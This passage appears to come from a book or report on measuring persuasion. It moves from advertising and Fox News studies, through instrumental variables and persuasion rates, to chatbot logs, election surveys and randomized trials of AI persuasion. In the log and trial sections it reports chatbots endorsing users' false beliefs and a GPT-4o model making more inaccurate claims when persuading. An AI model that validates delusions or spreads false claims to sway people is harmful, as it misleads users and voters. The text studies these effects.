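Suppose customers spend $5 a week on average, with a standard deviation of $50, and an ad raises the average by 5 percent, or 25 cents. The experiment needs 16 × (50 / 0.25)² = 640,000 people per group. If the ad raises spending by only 1 percent, the experiment needs 25 times as many, or 16 million per group. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

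Small effects are even harder to measure without randomization. The 25 cents is only 0.005 standard deviations, so if people who saw the ad would have spent 25 cents more anyway, comparing them with people who didn't see it would make the effect look twice as large. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias, which is why billions of records at Facebook did not make the adjusted estimates accurate.

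These numbers depend on the outcome being measured. Relative to the variation between people, the conversations that raised support for petitions by 0.15 standard deviations had an effect 30 times as large as advertising's effect on sales. A study of stated attitudes can therefore be far smaller than a study of sales.

### The spread of Fox News

Votes are harder to study than purchases because the ballot is secret, so researchers usually use vote totals for whole areas. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) studied Fox News, a conservative cable channel that launched in October 1996. By November 2000, cable systems carried it in about 20 percent of the 9,256 US towns in their data.

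The variation came from the order in which local cable companies added Fox News. Most towns had only one cable company, which could carry a limited number of channels. Timing also depended on Fox News's deals with the cable companies' parent companies. AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign with Fox News, carried it in 32.5 percent of its towns in the sample. Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5 percent. Neighboring towns could therefore get the channel years apart.

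DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections. They compared towns in the same congressional district or county and adjusted for demographics and the size of the cable system. Without these controls, the channel appears to have reduced the Republican share, because the average share rose by 5.9 points in towns with Fox News and by 7.1 points in towns without it. That comparison is misleading because towns with Fox News were more urban and had much larger cable systems.

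That estimate depends on statistical adjustment, which performed badly at Facebook. But in this case no algorithm was selecting individual voters who were likely to be persuaded, and the researchers could test whether the remaining variation in which towns got Fox News was related to politics. After the adjustments, a town's vote in 1996 did not predict whether it got the channel. Whether a town had the channel in 2000 did not predict how its vote had changed between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, before the channel could have had an effect. Towns that added it between 2000 and 2003 showed no unusual change in voting before 2000.

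The first stage, the effect of cable availability on viewing, was small. Across 568 towns with survey data, having Fox News on cable raised the share of residents who watched at least one full half hour a week by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. In towns without Fox News on cable, about 2.6 percent of residents watched that much, perhaps by satellite.

The main threat to the exclusion restriction is that cable companies that added Fox News may have changed other things about local television at the same time. Towns with Fox News had an average of 44.5 cable channels, compared with 24.7 elsewhere, and more entertainment options could affect voting by drawing people away from other news. Adjusting for the number of channels reduces this concern, as does the finding that the availability of Fox News had no detectable effect on how many people watched CNN, a rival news channel.

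The result is sensitive to choices about the data. An earlier draft by the same researchers found no effect. It gave small towns the same weight as large ones, covered four fewer states and included several hundred towns with unreliable data. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, also found that nearly 40 percent of the places the original study counted as lacking Fox News on cable in 2000 actually had it. With better records, they estimated the effect at 0.26 to 0.36 points.

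### Channel position as an instrument

By 2002, the vast majority of cable subscribers could get Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its position in the local channel lineup. People flicking through channels tend to start at low numbers, where the most popular channels are, and are more likely to stop at channel 25 than at channel 65. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, and these positions rarely changed afterward. Fox News's position therefore depended partly on when a local system upgraded its equipment and which other channels it was adding at the time.

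In the first stage, people watched Fox News for about 2.5 more minutes per week for each standard deviation that the channel was lower in the lineup. The F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, was 39, compared with a common minimum of 10. In the 2008 election, those extra minutes raised the Republican vote share by about 0.3 percentage points among the people whose viewing the channel position changed, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.6 points. When the researchers compared only places within the same county, the estimate was similar but the interval included zero.

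The instrument, Fox News's channel position, would not be independent of local politics if cable companies had given the channel better positions in places that already liked it. Martin and Yurukoglu checked this with satellite subscribers, who live in the same zip codes but get a national lineup. The channel's position on local cable did not predict how much these subscribers watched it, nor did it predict Republican votes or donations in 1996.

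The exclusion restriction faces a different threat, because moving one channel can change how much people watch others. Some cable managers grouped news channels together, so where Fox News had a low channel number, its rivals might have had low numbers too. The researchers adjusted for the position of MSNBC, another news channel, and for the total number of channels. Even so, part of the effect could come from viewers giving up other programs, and the study cannot fully separate this from the effect of Fox News itself.

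The instrument produced a larger estimate than a simple comparison of viewing and voting, the opposite of what happened with ads. Martin and Yurukoglu give two likely reasons. The viewing data were noisy, which weakens a simple correlation, and the compliers were probably more centrist than the typical Fox News viewer, so they were easier to persuade. A simple comparison can therefore be biased in either direction, and the two estimates can also differ because they describe different people.

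This matters when researchers scale up the result. In an interview with the American Economic Association (AEA), Yurukoglu said that small changes in viewing imply large effects across the channel's whole audience. A model built on these estimates predicts that removing Fox News from cable would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The 2000 figure is close to the estimates based on availability, although those measure the channel's effect in places that had it rather than the effect of removing it everywhere. The later figures can't be checked against similar estimates, and they depend on assumptions about how committed viewers respond to hours of viewing, even though the instrument shifted viewing by only minutes.

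### The persuasion rate

The Fox News effect of 0.4 to 0.7 points combines how many people watched with how strongly the channel influenced them. Researchers use the persuasion rate, f, to separate the two. It is the share of people not already convinced whom a message moves to the promoted view or act:

f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × [1 / (1 − y0)]

Here, y is the share of people who act, y0 is the share who would act with no message, and e is the share exposed to the message. T marks the places or groups where the message was more available, and C marks those used for comparison. The first bracket is the Wald ratio. The second adjusts for people who would have acted anyway, whom the message cannot persuade.

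Suppose a television program urges people to sign a petition that 40 percent would sign without it. In one town, 50 percent of people see the program and 43 percent sign. In a comparison town with poor reception, 10 percent see it and 40.6 percent sign. Then:

f = [(0.43 − 0.406) / (0.50 − 0.10)] × [1 / (1 − 0.40)] = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10

The program persuades 10 percent of the viewers who would not otherwise have signed. If 90 percent of people would have signed anyway, the same Wald ratio of 6 points would mean a persuasion rate of 60 percent. Comparing effects in percentage points can therefore mislead when studies start from different levels of support.

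DellaVigna and Kaplan adapted the formula because Fox News could win votes both from Democrats and from people who would not have voted. They estimated that the channel persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending mostly on how they defined a viewer. Counting people who watched at least half an hour in a week gives estimates of 12 and 28 percent, depending on whether the comparison is within districts or counties. Counting people who said they had watched at all in the past week, a much larger group, lowers the estimates to 3 and 8 percent. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter by DellaVigna and Kaplan, gives a baseline of 4 to 8 percent.

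The stricter definition may also violate the exclusion restriction. Putting Fox News on cable could influence people who watched for only ten minutes, but this definition counts them as unexposed and attributes any effect on their votes to heavier viewers. A study of chatbots would have the same problem if it counted only daily users as exposed.

### What an instrument can identify

The formula's single number describes the whole population only under strong assumptions. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, worked out what researchers can learn without those assumptions. They use potential outcomes to define the persuasion rate as the chance that a person who would not act without the message would act with it. They also assume that the message never stops anyone from acting.

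That last assumption fails in the phone example at the start, where the chatbot's advice raised purchases from 45 to 60 in 100. A calculation that relied on the assumption would give a persuasion rate of 15 / 55, or 27 percent. But the advice persuaded 20 of the 55 people who would not have bought the phone, or 36 percent, and put off 5 who would have bought it.

If the assumption holds and the instrument is valid, researchers can calculate the persuasion rate among compliers. In the petition example, if monotonicity holds, 10 percent of people are always-takers, who would see the program in either town, 50 percent are never-takers and 40 percent are compliers. The complier rate is the difference in signing divided by the share of people who are compliers and would not sign without the program:

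0.024 / (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.10

The 0.60 is the share of compliers who would not sign without the program. It equals the share in the whole population only because the example makes everyone alike. If only 20 percent of compliers would have signed without the program, the denominator would be 0.40 × 0.80 and the complier rate would be 7.5 percent, but the usual formula would still give 10 percent.

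Researchers need to observe exposure and action in the same people to find the right denominator. The Fox News study took votes from official counts and viewing from a separate survey. With data like these, researchers can generally put only upper and lower limits on the complier rate.

For the whole population, the instrument gives only a range even with complete data, because the effects on always-takers and never-takers remain unknown. The lowest possible rate assumes that the program has no effect on either group:

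(yT − yC) / (1 − yC) = 0.024 / 0.594, or about 4 percent

The highest possible persuasion rate assumes that the program would persuade every never-taker and that no always-taker would have signed without it. In that case, 73 percent of people would sign if everyone saw the program and 36 percent would if nobody did, which gives a persuasion rate of 0.37 / 0.64, or about 58 percent. The data therefore fit any rate between 4 and 58 percent.

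The lower limit uses only the instrument and the outcome. Jun and Lee prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, this limit is the same whether researchers observe exposure in the same people, in a separate survey or not at all. A researcher who knew only how many people signed in each town could still conclude that the program's persuasion rate was at least 4 percent.

An instrument with many levels can narrow the range. Jun and Lee show that if it could shift exposure from almost nobody to almost everybody, leaving no always-takers or never-takers, researchers could calculate the rate for the whole population. Channel position has many levels, but it changed viewing by far too little to allow this.

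Access to some services depends instead on a cutoff, such as a minimum age. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) extends the approach to these cases by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff. If the cutoff fully determines exposure, researchers can calculate the persuasion rate exactly, but only for people at the cutoff.

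## Chatbot logs, surveys and election results

The studies of eBay, Facebook and Fox News compared people or towns with different levels of exposure. Much of the evidence about chatbots in everyday use has no such comparison. AI companies count the topics people ask their chatbots about, pollsters ask people whether they use chatbots, and commentators look for signs of AI influence in election results.

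The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined to answer at first. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting, and Claude gave her links to voter guides. Anthropic's records would contain this exchange, but not how Taylor voted or how she would have voted if she had found the same guides with a search engine.

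### How often people ask about politics

A chatbot company's logs record what its chatbot told people, so they are very good evidence of exposure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations in one week, some time before the election. About 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. About 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. For this kind of analysis, Anthropic has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each.

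At most 25 conversations make up 0.01 percent of a sample of 250,000, so these requests were rare, but their exact rate is uncertain. The rate also depends on when it is measured. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 percent of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, ten times the share in the earlier sample. Most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding.

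The share of conversations counted as political also depends on the definition used. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, used Anthropic data from April and May 2026 and put politics at about half a percent of US conversations. That is far below 5.75 percent, partly because it counted only conversations whose main subject was politics. About 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

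The same analysis used the timing of primary elections as a natural experiment. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4 percent in April to 0.5 percent in May, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Eight states is a small sample, but in the same comparison across 210 topics, only two rose more than politics.

This is good evidence that elections cause people to ask chatbots about politics, but it doesn't show whether the answers affected anyone's vote. The primaries couldn't serve as an instrument for measuring that effect, because a primary also brings ads, news coverage and arguments with relatives. These can all change political views without a chatbot, so the exclusion restriction would fail.

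### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

Some researchers have searched logs for signs of harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion potential, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
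- Value judgment distortion potential, where the user leaves moral judgments to the AI.
- Action distortion potential, where the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending romantic messages that the AI wrote.

Of the three risks, reality distortion potential was the most common at the severe level, at 0.076 percent of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

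Errors by the rating model matter more when the category is this rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would make up 0.05 percent of conversations. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a rating one level too high could still label a moderate conversation as severe.

These figures describe what could happen to the user. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret about a message the AI had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

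That argument accounts for harm that leaves no trace in the log, but not for harm that would have happened without Claude. In the conversations with reality distortion potential, the AI more often endorsed what users already believed than invented something false, and users typically sought out the distortions and built on them. Someone who arrives convinced that colleagues are spying on them might act on that belief whatever the chatbot says. Correlated demand on Amazon poses the same difficulty, because shoppers clicked on recommendations for things they already wanted.

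Suppose that in 100,000 conversations, 48 people act on a false belief that the chatbot endorsed, and 30 of them would have done so anyway, so the chatbot caused 18 of the cases. If it also caused 10 cases that don't appear in the log, the true total is 28, and the log's count of 48 is too high. If it caused 50 such cases, the true total is 68, and the count is too low. We can't tell from the log which is true. The count also doesn't subtract cases in which the chatbot talked somebody out of a false belief, so it doesn't measure the net effect.

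Trends over time have a similar problem. In conversations that users had submitted with feedback, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the mix of people submitting feedback may also have changed, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether a conversation did harm.

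### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or affectionate language. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day.

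The classifiers generally found more emotional cues in the power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues. Very heavy use was also correlated with self-reported signs of emotional dependence. But people choose how much they use ChatGPT, so the correlation could arise because heavy use makes people more dependent or because people who are already lonely use it more. The team also ran a four-week randomized trial, which, unlike the logs, can separate these explanations.

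### What people tell pollsters

Logs cover one company's product, while surveys can cover the whole population. Three US surveys in 2026 asked about using AI for election information. The AP-NORC Center's results appear in Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the Pew Research Center's in Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. The polling firm Change Research's results appear in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

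| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% of adults |
| AP-NORC, September | Have used or plan to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% of adults |
| Pew, October | Use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |
| Change Research, May | Are very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% of registered voters |

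The AP-NORC figures are higher than Pew's partly because they include plans. They also cover AI in general, which some people may take to include the generated summaries in search results.

Ten percent of adults using AI to choose a candidate and Anthropic's finding that 0.01 percent of conversations asked for a voting recommendation can both be true, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations. If one user in ten asks for voting advice once, and the average user has 200 conversations in that period, these requests make up only 0.05 percent of the total. Many people who planned to ask had probably not done so by the week that Anthropic sampled. Claude's users also do a lot of programming (about 40 percent of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?*), which lowers the share of every other topic.

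None of these questions asked whether AI had changed anyone's vote, and people may be unable to answer that accurately. Taylor knows she used Claude, but not how she would have voted without it. She could credit Claude for choices she would have made anyway using a party's voter guide. Or she could remember a fact about a candidate, forget that it came from Claude, and report no influence. A survey can therefore overstate or understate the effect even if everyone answers honestly.

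It is even harder to get accurate answers about deception. In the *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026), 40 percent of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. Anyone who still believes a fake ad will answer no, so the survey misses the most successful deceptions. Some people may also answer yes because they wrongly think a genuine ad was fake. And an ad can fool someone without changing their vote.

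Phang and colleagues warn that survey answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. They surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users and linked the answers to each person's usage. Power users and a random sample of users gave broadly similar answers, even though classifiers found more emotional cues among power users. The people who chose to fill in the survey may not be typical. Linking surveys to logs means people don't have to remember how much they used a chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would have felt without it.

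### Campaign ads and polling errors

Election results are another possible source of evidence, and they don't depend on self-reports, which may be unreliable. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI is very persuasive in experiments but that there is no evidence of it persuading people in real politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, with Republicans accounting for about 90 percent. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had changed minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

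This makes a very large effect less likely. But if the ads gained Republicans half a point while other errors made the polls underestimate Democrats by 4.5 points, the result would be the same four-point miss. The Fox News effect was about that small, and it couldn't be seen in the raw vote totals either.

The polls could have been wrong for many other reasons. Before the election, Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warned about fake respondents and surveys that use AI to simulate people's answers. And if ads had changed minds early in the campaign, the final polls would have reflected the change, so it would not have caused a gap between the polls and the result.

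The spending figures also measure exposure to ads rather than to chatbot conversations, so the failure of an AI-generated ad would be weak evidence about conversations. The Republicans' share of ad spending doesn't show which party used chatbots more, either. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democrat in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, whose campaign used AI chatbots to text voters. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, using material the campaign has approved.

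Tadepalli gives more direct evidence about such texts. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that means 1,700 responses and 170 to 340 long conversations. If the chatbot won over 5 percent of respondents, the campaign would gain 85 votes, an intent-to-treat effect of 0.085 percentage points.

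An effect this small would be almost impossible to see in election results. An experiment would need about 5.5 million voters per group to detect it reliably, according to the formula used earlier for advertising and assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 for a close two-way vote. The low response rate supports Tadepalli's view that the texts had little overall effect. But it doesn't measure how persuasive the chatbot was to people who did respond, and without the response rate for texts from human volunteers, we can't conclude that AI did worse than volunteers would have.

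Tadepalli also points to covert foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is stronger evidence than the polling error, since posts that almost nobody reads can't change many minds. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and these may have been less skillful than the ones it missed.

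### Getting people's attention

Tadepalli attributes the gap to experimental conditions that make persuasion easy. Participants sign up, pay attention to long conversations and trust the AI by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that being persuasive is easy but getting people's attention is difficult.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI, compared with 10,000 with traditional methods. AI's advantage is limited because a campaign still has to pay to reach voters, even if the conversations cost almost nothing.

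This argument is about the first stage, which was only 1.7 percent in the texting campaign but is far higher when participants have signed up to talk to a chatbot. AI can therefore be very persuasive in experiments even if AI campaigns achieve little.

But the attention problem mostly disappears when people go to an assistant themselves, as Taylor did, and as others did when they asked Claude about elections on Election Day. Unlike a campaign's chatbot, a general assistant usually has no instructions to promote a candidate, so its effect depends on which facts and sources it includes and whether they favor one side.

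People who ask for help may also respond differently from participants in an experiment. Someone who asks about a race is probably unsure about it, so the answer could influence them more. But people can also ask for material that fits their existing views, as Taylor did when she requested progressive sources, and then the answer may change little.

### Small effects and many users

A small effect could still decide a close race. Suppose 100,000 people vote and 10 percent of them use an assistant to help them choose. If assistants move a net 2 percent of those users from one candidate to the other, 200 votes change hands. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 400 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. That would reverse the result only if the margin were under 400 votes, and it would be far too small to distinguish from a four-point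 polling error.

This calculation uses the net change, so if the assistant switches 150 people to one candidate and 50 to the other, the margin changes by only 200 votes. Rival campaigns that both use AI may likewise partly cancel each other out. A popular assistant that consistently favored one side would push all its users in the same direction, so even a slight lean could affect the result more than a much more persuasive chatbot that both parties used.

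*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* argues that even half a percent of all conversations with a popular chatbot can involve a very large number of people. It compares this to Facebook, whose executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6 percent of what people saw in their feeds, though many people still thought that a service with billions of users could affect elections. With a billion users, changing the mind of one in 10,000 would affect 100,000 people. Usage figures can't be used to tell whether chatbots have even that much effect.

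Chatbots may also affect votes more in judicial races and ballot measures than in the key races that Tadepalli considered. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in these contests, whereas voters in key races hear about the candidates from many sources. A voter who has never heard of either candidate for judge might otherwise guess, follow a party's recommendation or leave that part of the ballot blank, so a single chatbot answer could decide their vote. Pollsters rarely survey judicial races and ballot measures, so even a large effect there could go unnoticed.

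## Experiments that assign people one conversation

Logs, surveys and election results cannot show what people would have believed without a chatbot. Researchers can supply that comparison by deciding at random who has a persuasive conversation. The usual experiment runs as follows:

1. Researchers recruit adults through a platform such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.
2. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, often from 0 to 100.
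3. A computer randomly assigns each person to a chatbot with instructions to change their mind or to a placebo chat about a neutral topic.
4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. In some studies, researchers ask the same question weeks or months later.

Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 61 in the persuasion group and from 50 to 52 in the placebo group. The effect is 61 − 52, or 9 points. Agreement would have risen by the other 2 points anyway, perhaps because people thought harder about the question the second time.

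Random assignment makes the groups comparable even without the first rating, but that rating makes the estimate more precise. Detecting a 3-point effect takes 1,600 people per group if ratings have a standard deviation of 30, by the formula used earlier for advertising. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64 percent of the variance, so 576 people per group are enough.

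Almost everyone assigned to a conversation has one, so the intent-to-treat effect is nearly the same as the effect of the conversation itself. But it is an average for people who sign up for paid surveys, and the researchers paid them to have the conversation and chose its topic.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 UK adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points.

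The researchers compared different models and randomly varied their instructions and training. Models given ten times as much computing power in their initial training shifted people's views by 1.6 points more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. Despite widespread concern about personalized persuasion, giving the AI information about the person added only 0.4 points.

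Telling the AI to use facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. With the instruction to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but only 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. The false claims don't seem to be why it was more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

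Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the 2.3 points are a causal effect of the instruction. Attributing them to the facts themselves requires assuming that the instruction changed persuasion only through the facts (an exclusion restriction), but it may also have made the AI's replies longer or more confident. The result also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction with US participants and found that the instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, cutting the model's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

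### Candidates and conspiracy theories

Lin and colleagues ran experiments in the US, Canada and Poland to test whether chatbots could change people's views of election candidates (*Nature*, December 2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the US experiment, in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

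This is a change in an average rating, so it doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of Trump voters switched sides. Someone whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 20 will probably still vote for Trump. The effects were smaller in the US than in the other countries, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Chatbots Can Shift Voter Preferences by Up to 25%*, perhaps because Americans already had firm opinions of both candidates.

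404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the chatbots were more persuasive than video or television ads. But Chen and colleagues point out that Lin and colleagues took the figures for ads from earlier experiments, with different participants and settings. Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments directly compared chatbots with a campaign-style video on one issue, whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees. Chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and the video by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

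Other experiments have used chatbots to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still present two months later. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

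Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg run the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review of randomized trials on how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the Observatory's November 2026 estimate that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That average may not apply to elections or policy debates. The evidence usually supports a chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory, but people can disagree about a tax or a candidate even when they accept the same facts.

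### AI against expert persuaders

An effect measured against a neutral chat does not show whether AI persuades better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, funded the study. In the first three of its four experiments, AI and human persuaders argued for the same 10 policy positions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

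The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, got paid time for research, and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
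| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It narrowed the gap slightly, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

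The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, where people can't take in several hundred words at once.

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans. Some people give a different answer when asked twice, so the 48 percent includes changes that the conversation didn't cause. The 16.5-point gap between AI and human persuaders is better evidence of AI's influence, because those changes should be about equally common in both groups.

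### Guessing the purpose

Participants may work out what a study is for and give the answer they think the researchers want. A placebo chat doesn't remove this problem, because people who spend ten minutes with a chatbot that keeps defending higher bus fares get a much stronger hint than people who discuss gardening. The single-conversation part of the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. When people rated how likely the chatbot was to be trying to persuade them, it scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than the placebo chatbot.

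Guessing that a study is about persuasion can also make people resist. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that warning people about AI persuasion reduced its effect. Guessing the purpose could therefore make the measured effect too large or too small. This matters less when comparing AI with human persuaders, because participants in both groups face an attempt to change their minds.

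*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that when participants were contacted again five to ten months after the conversation, those who had talked to AI still differed from the control group. The paper presents this follow-up as a reply to the objection that participants were only being polite to the researchers. People who had only been polite would have had little reason to give the same answer so much later.

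The remaining effect was 1.9 points, down from 12.9 in the same conversations. Those 1.9 points are evidence that some of the original change was real, but they can't show how much of the other 11 points was a real change that faded and how much was never real.

### Choosing the comparison

The size of an effect also depends on what the control group does. A neutral chat is a good comparison for someone who would otherwise have spent no time on the issue, but a poor one for a voter who would have read a leaflet or searched the web.

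Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than the message. These figures imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, so most of the effect did not require a conversation. A company that replaces its leaflets with a chatbot could therefore expect a gain of about 3 points rather than the full 10.

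Some trials make the comparison more demanding by giving some control participants information about the topic. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 US adults just after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Some control participants chatted about an irrelevant topic, and others read a fact sheet about the attack. Conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the control group.

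Dropout can also bias the comparison. If the persuasive chatbot annoys some participants so much that they leave before the second rating, those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it is. In the 707-issue experiments, 2 to 4 percent of people dropped out after random assignment, and dropout differed somewhat between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that those who dropped out had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

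### How quickly the effect fades

In every long follow-up of political attitudes described here, the change faded substantially. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 707-issue experiments retained 36 to 42 percent of the original change. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that 57 percent of a chatbot's effect on an index of immigration attitudes remained after five weeks. The effect of a persuasive video by a teacher faded at almost the same rate, so the fading isn't specific to AI.

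In the study of expert persuaders, about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5.

Timing therefore matters. A conversation the day before an election could affect a vote even if the change would have disappeared by the following spring, but one a year earlier probably would not, unless the person had more of them in the meantime.

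### Signatures and money

Participants give up nothing when they give a rating, so some researchers have measured actions instead. In the first of the petition experiments described at the start, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 points. People also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organization behind the petition.

In the second experiment, signing rose by 19.7 points on average. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for raising support but the least effective for signing, which rose by 16.2 points. Letting it combine seven kinds of appeal, including emotion and concrete plans for acting, raised signing by 23.7 points. This limits what a campaign that mainly wants people to act can learn from the 707-issue experiments.

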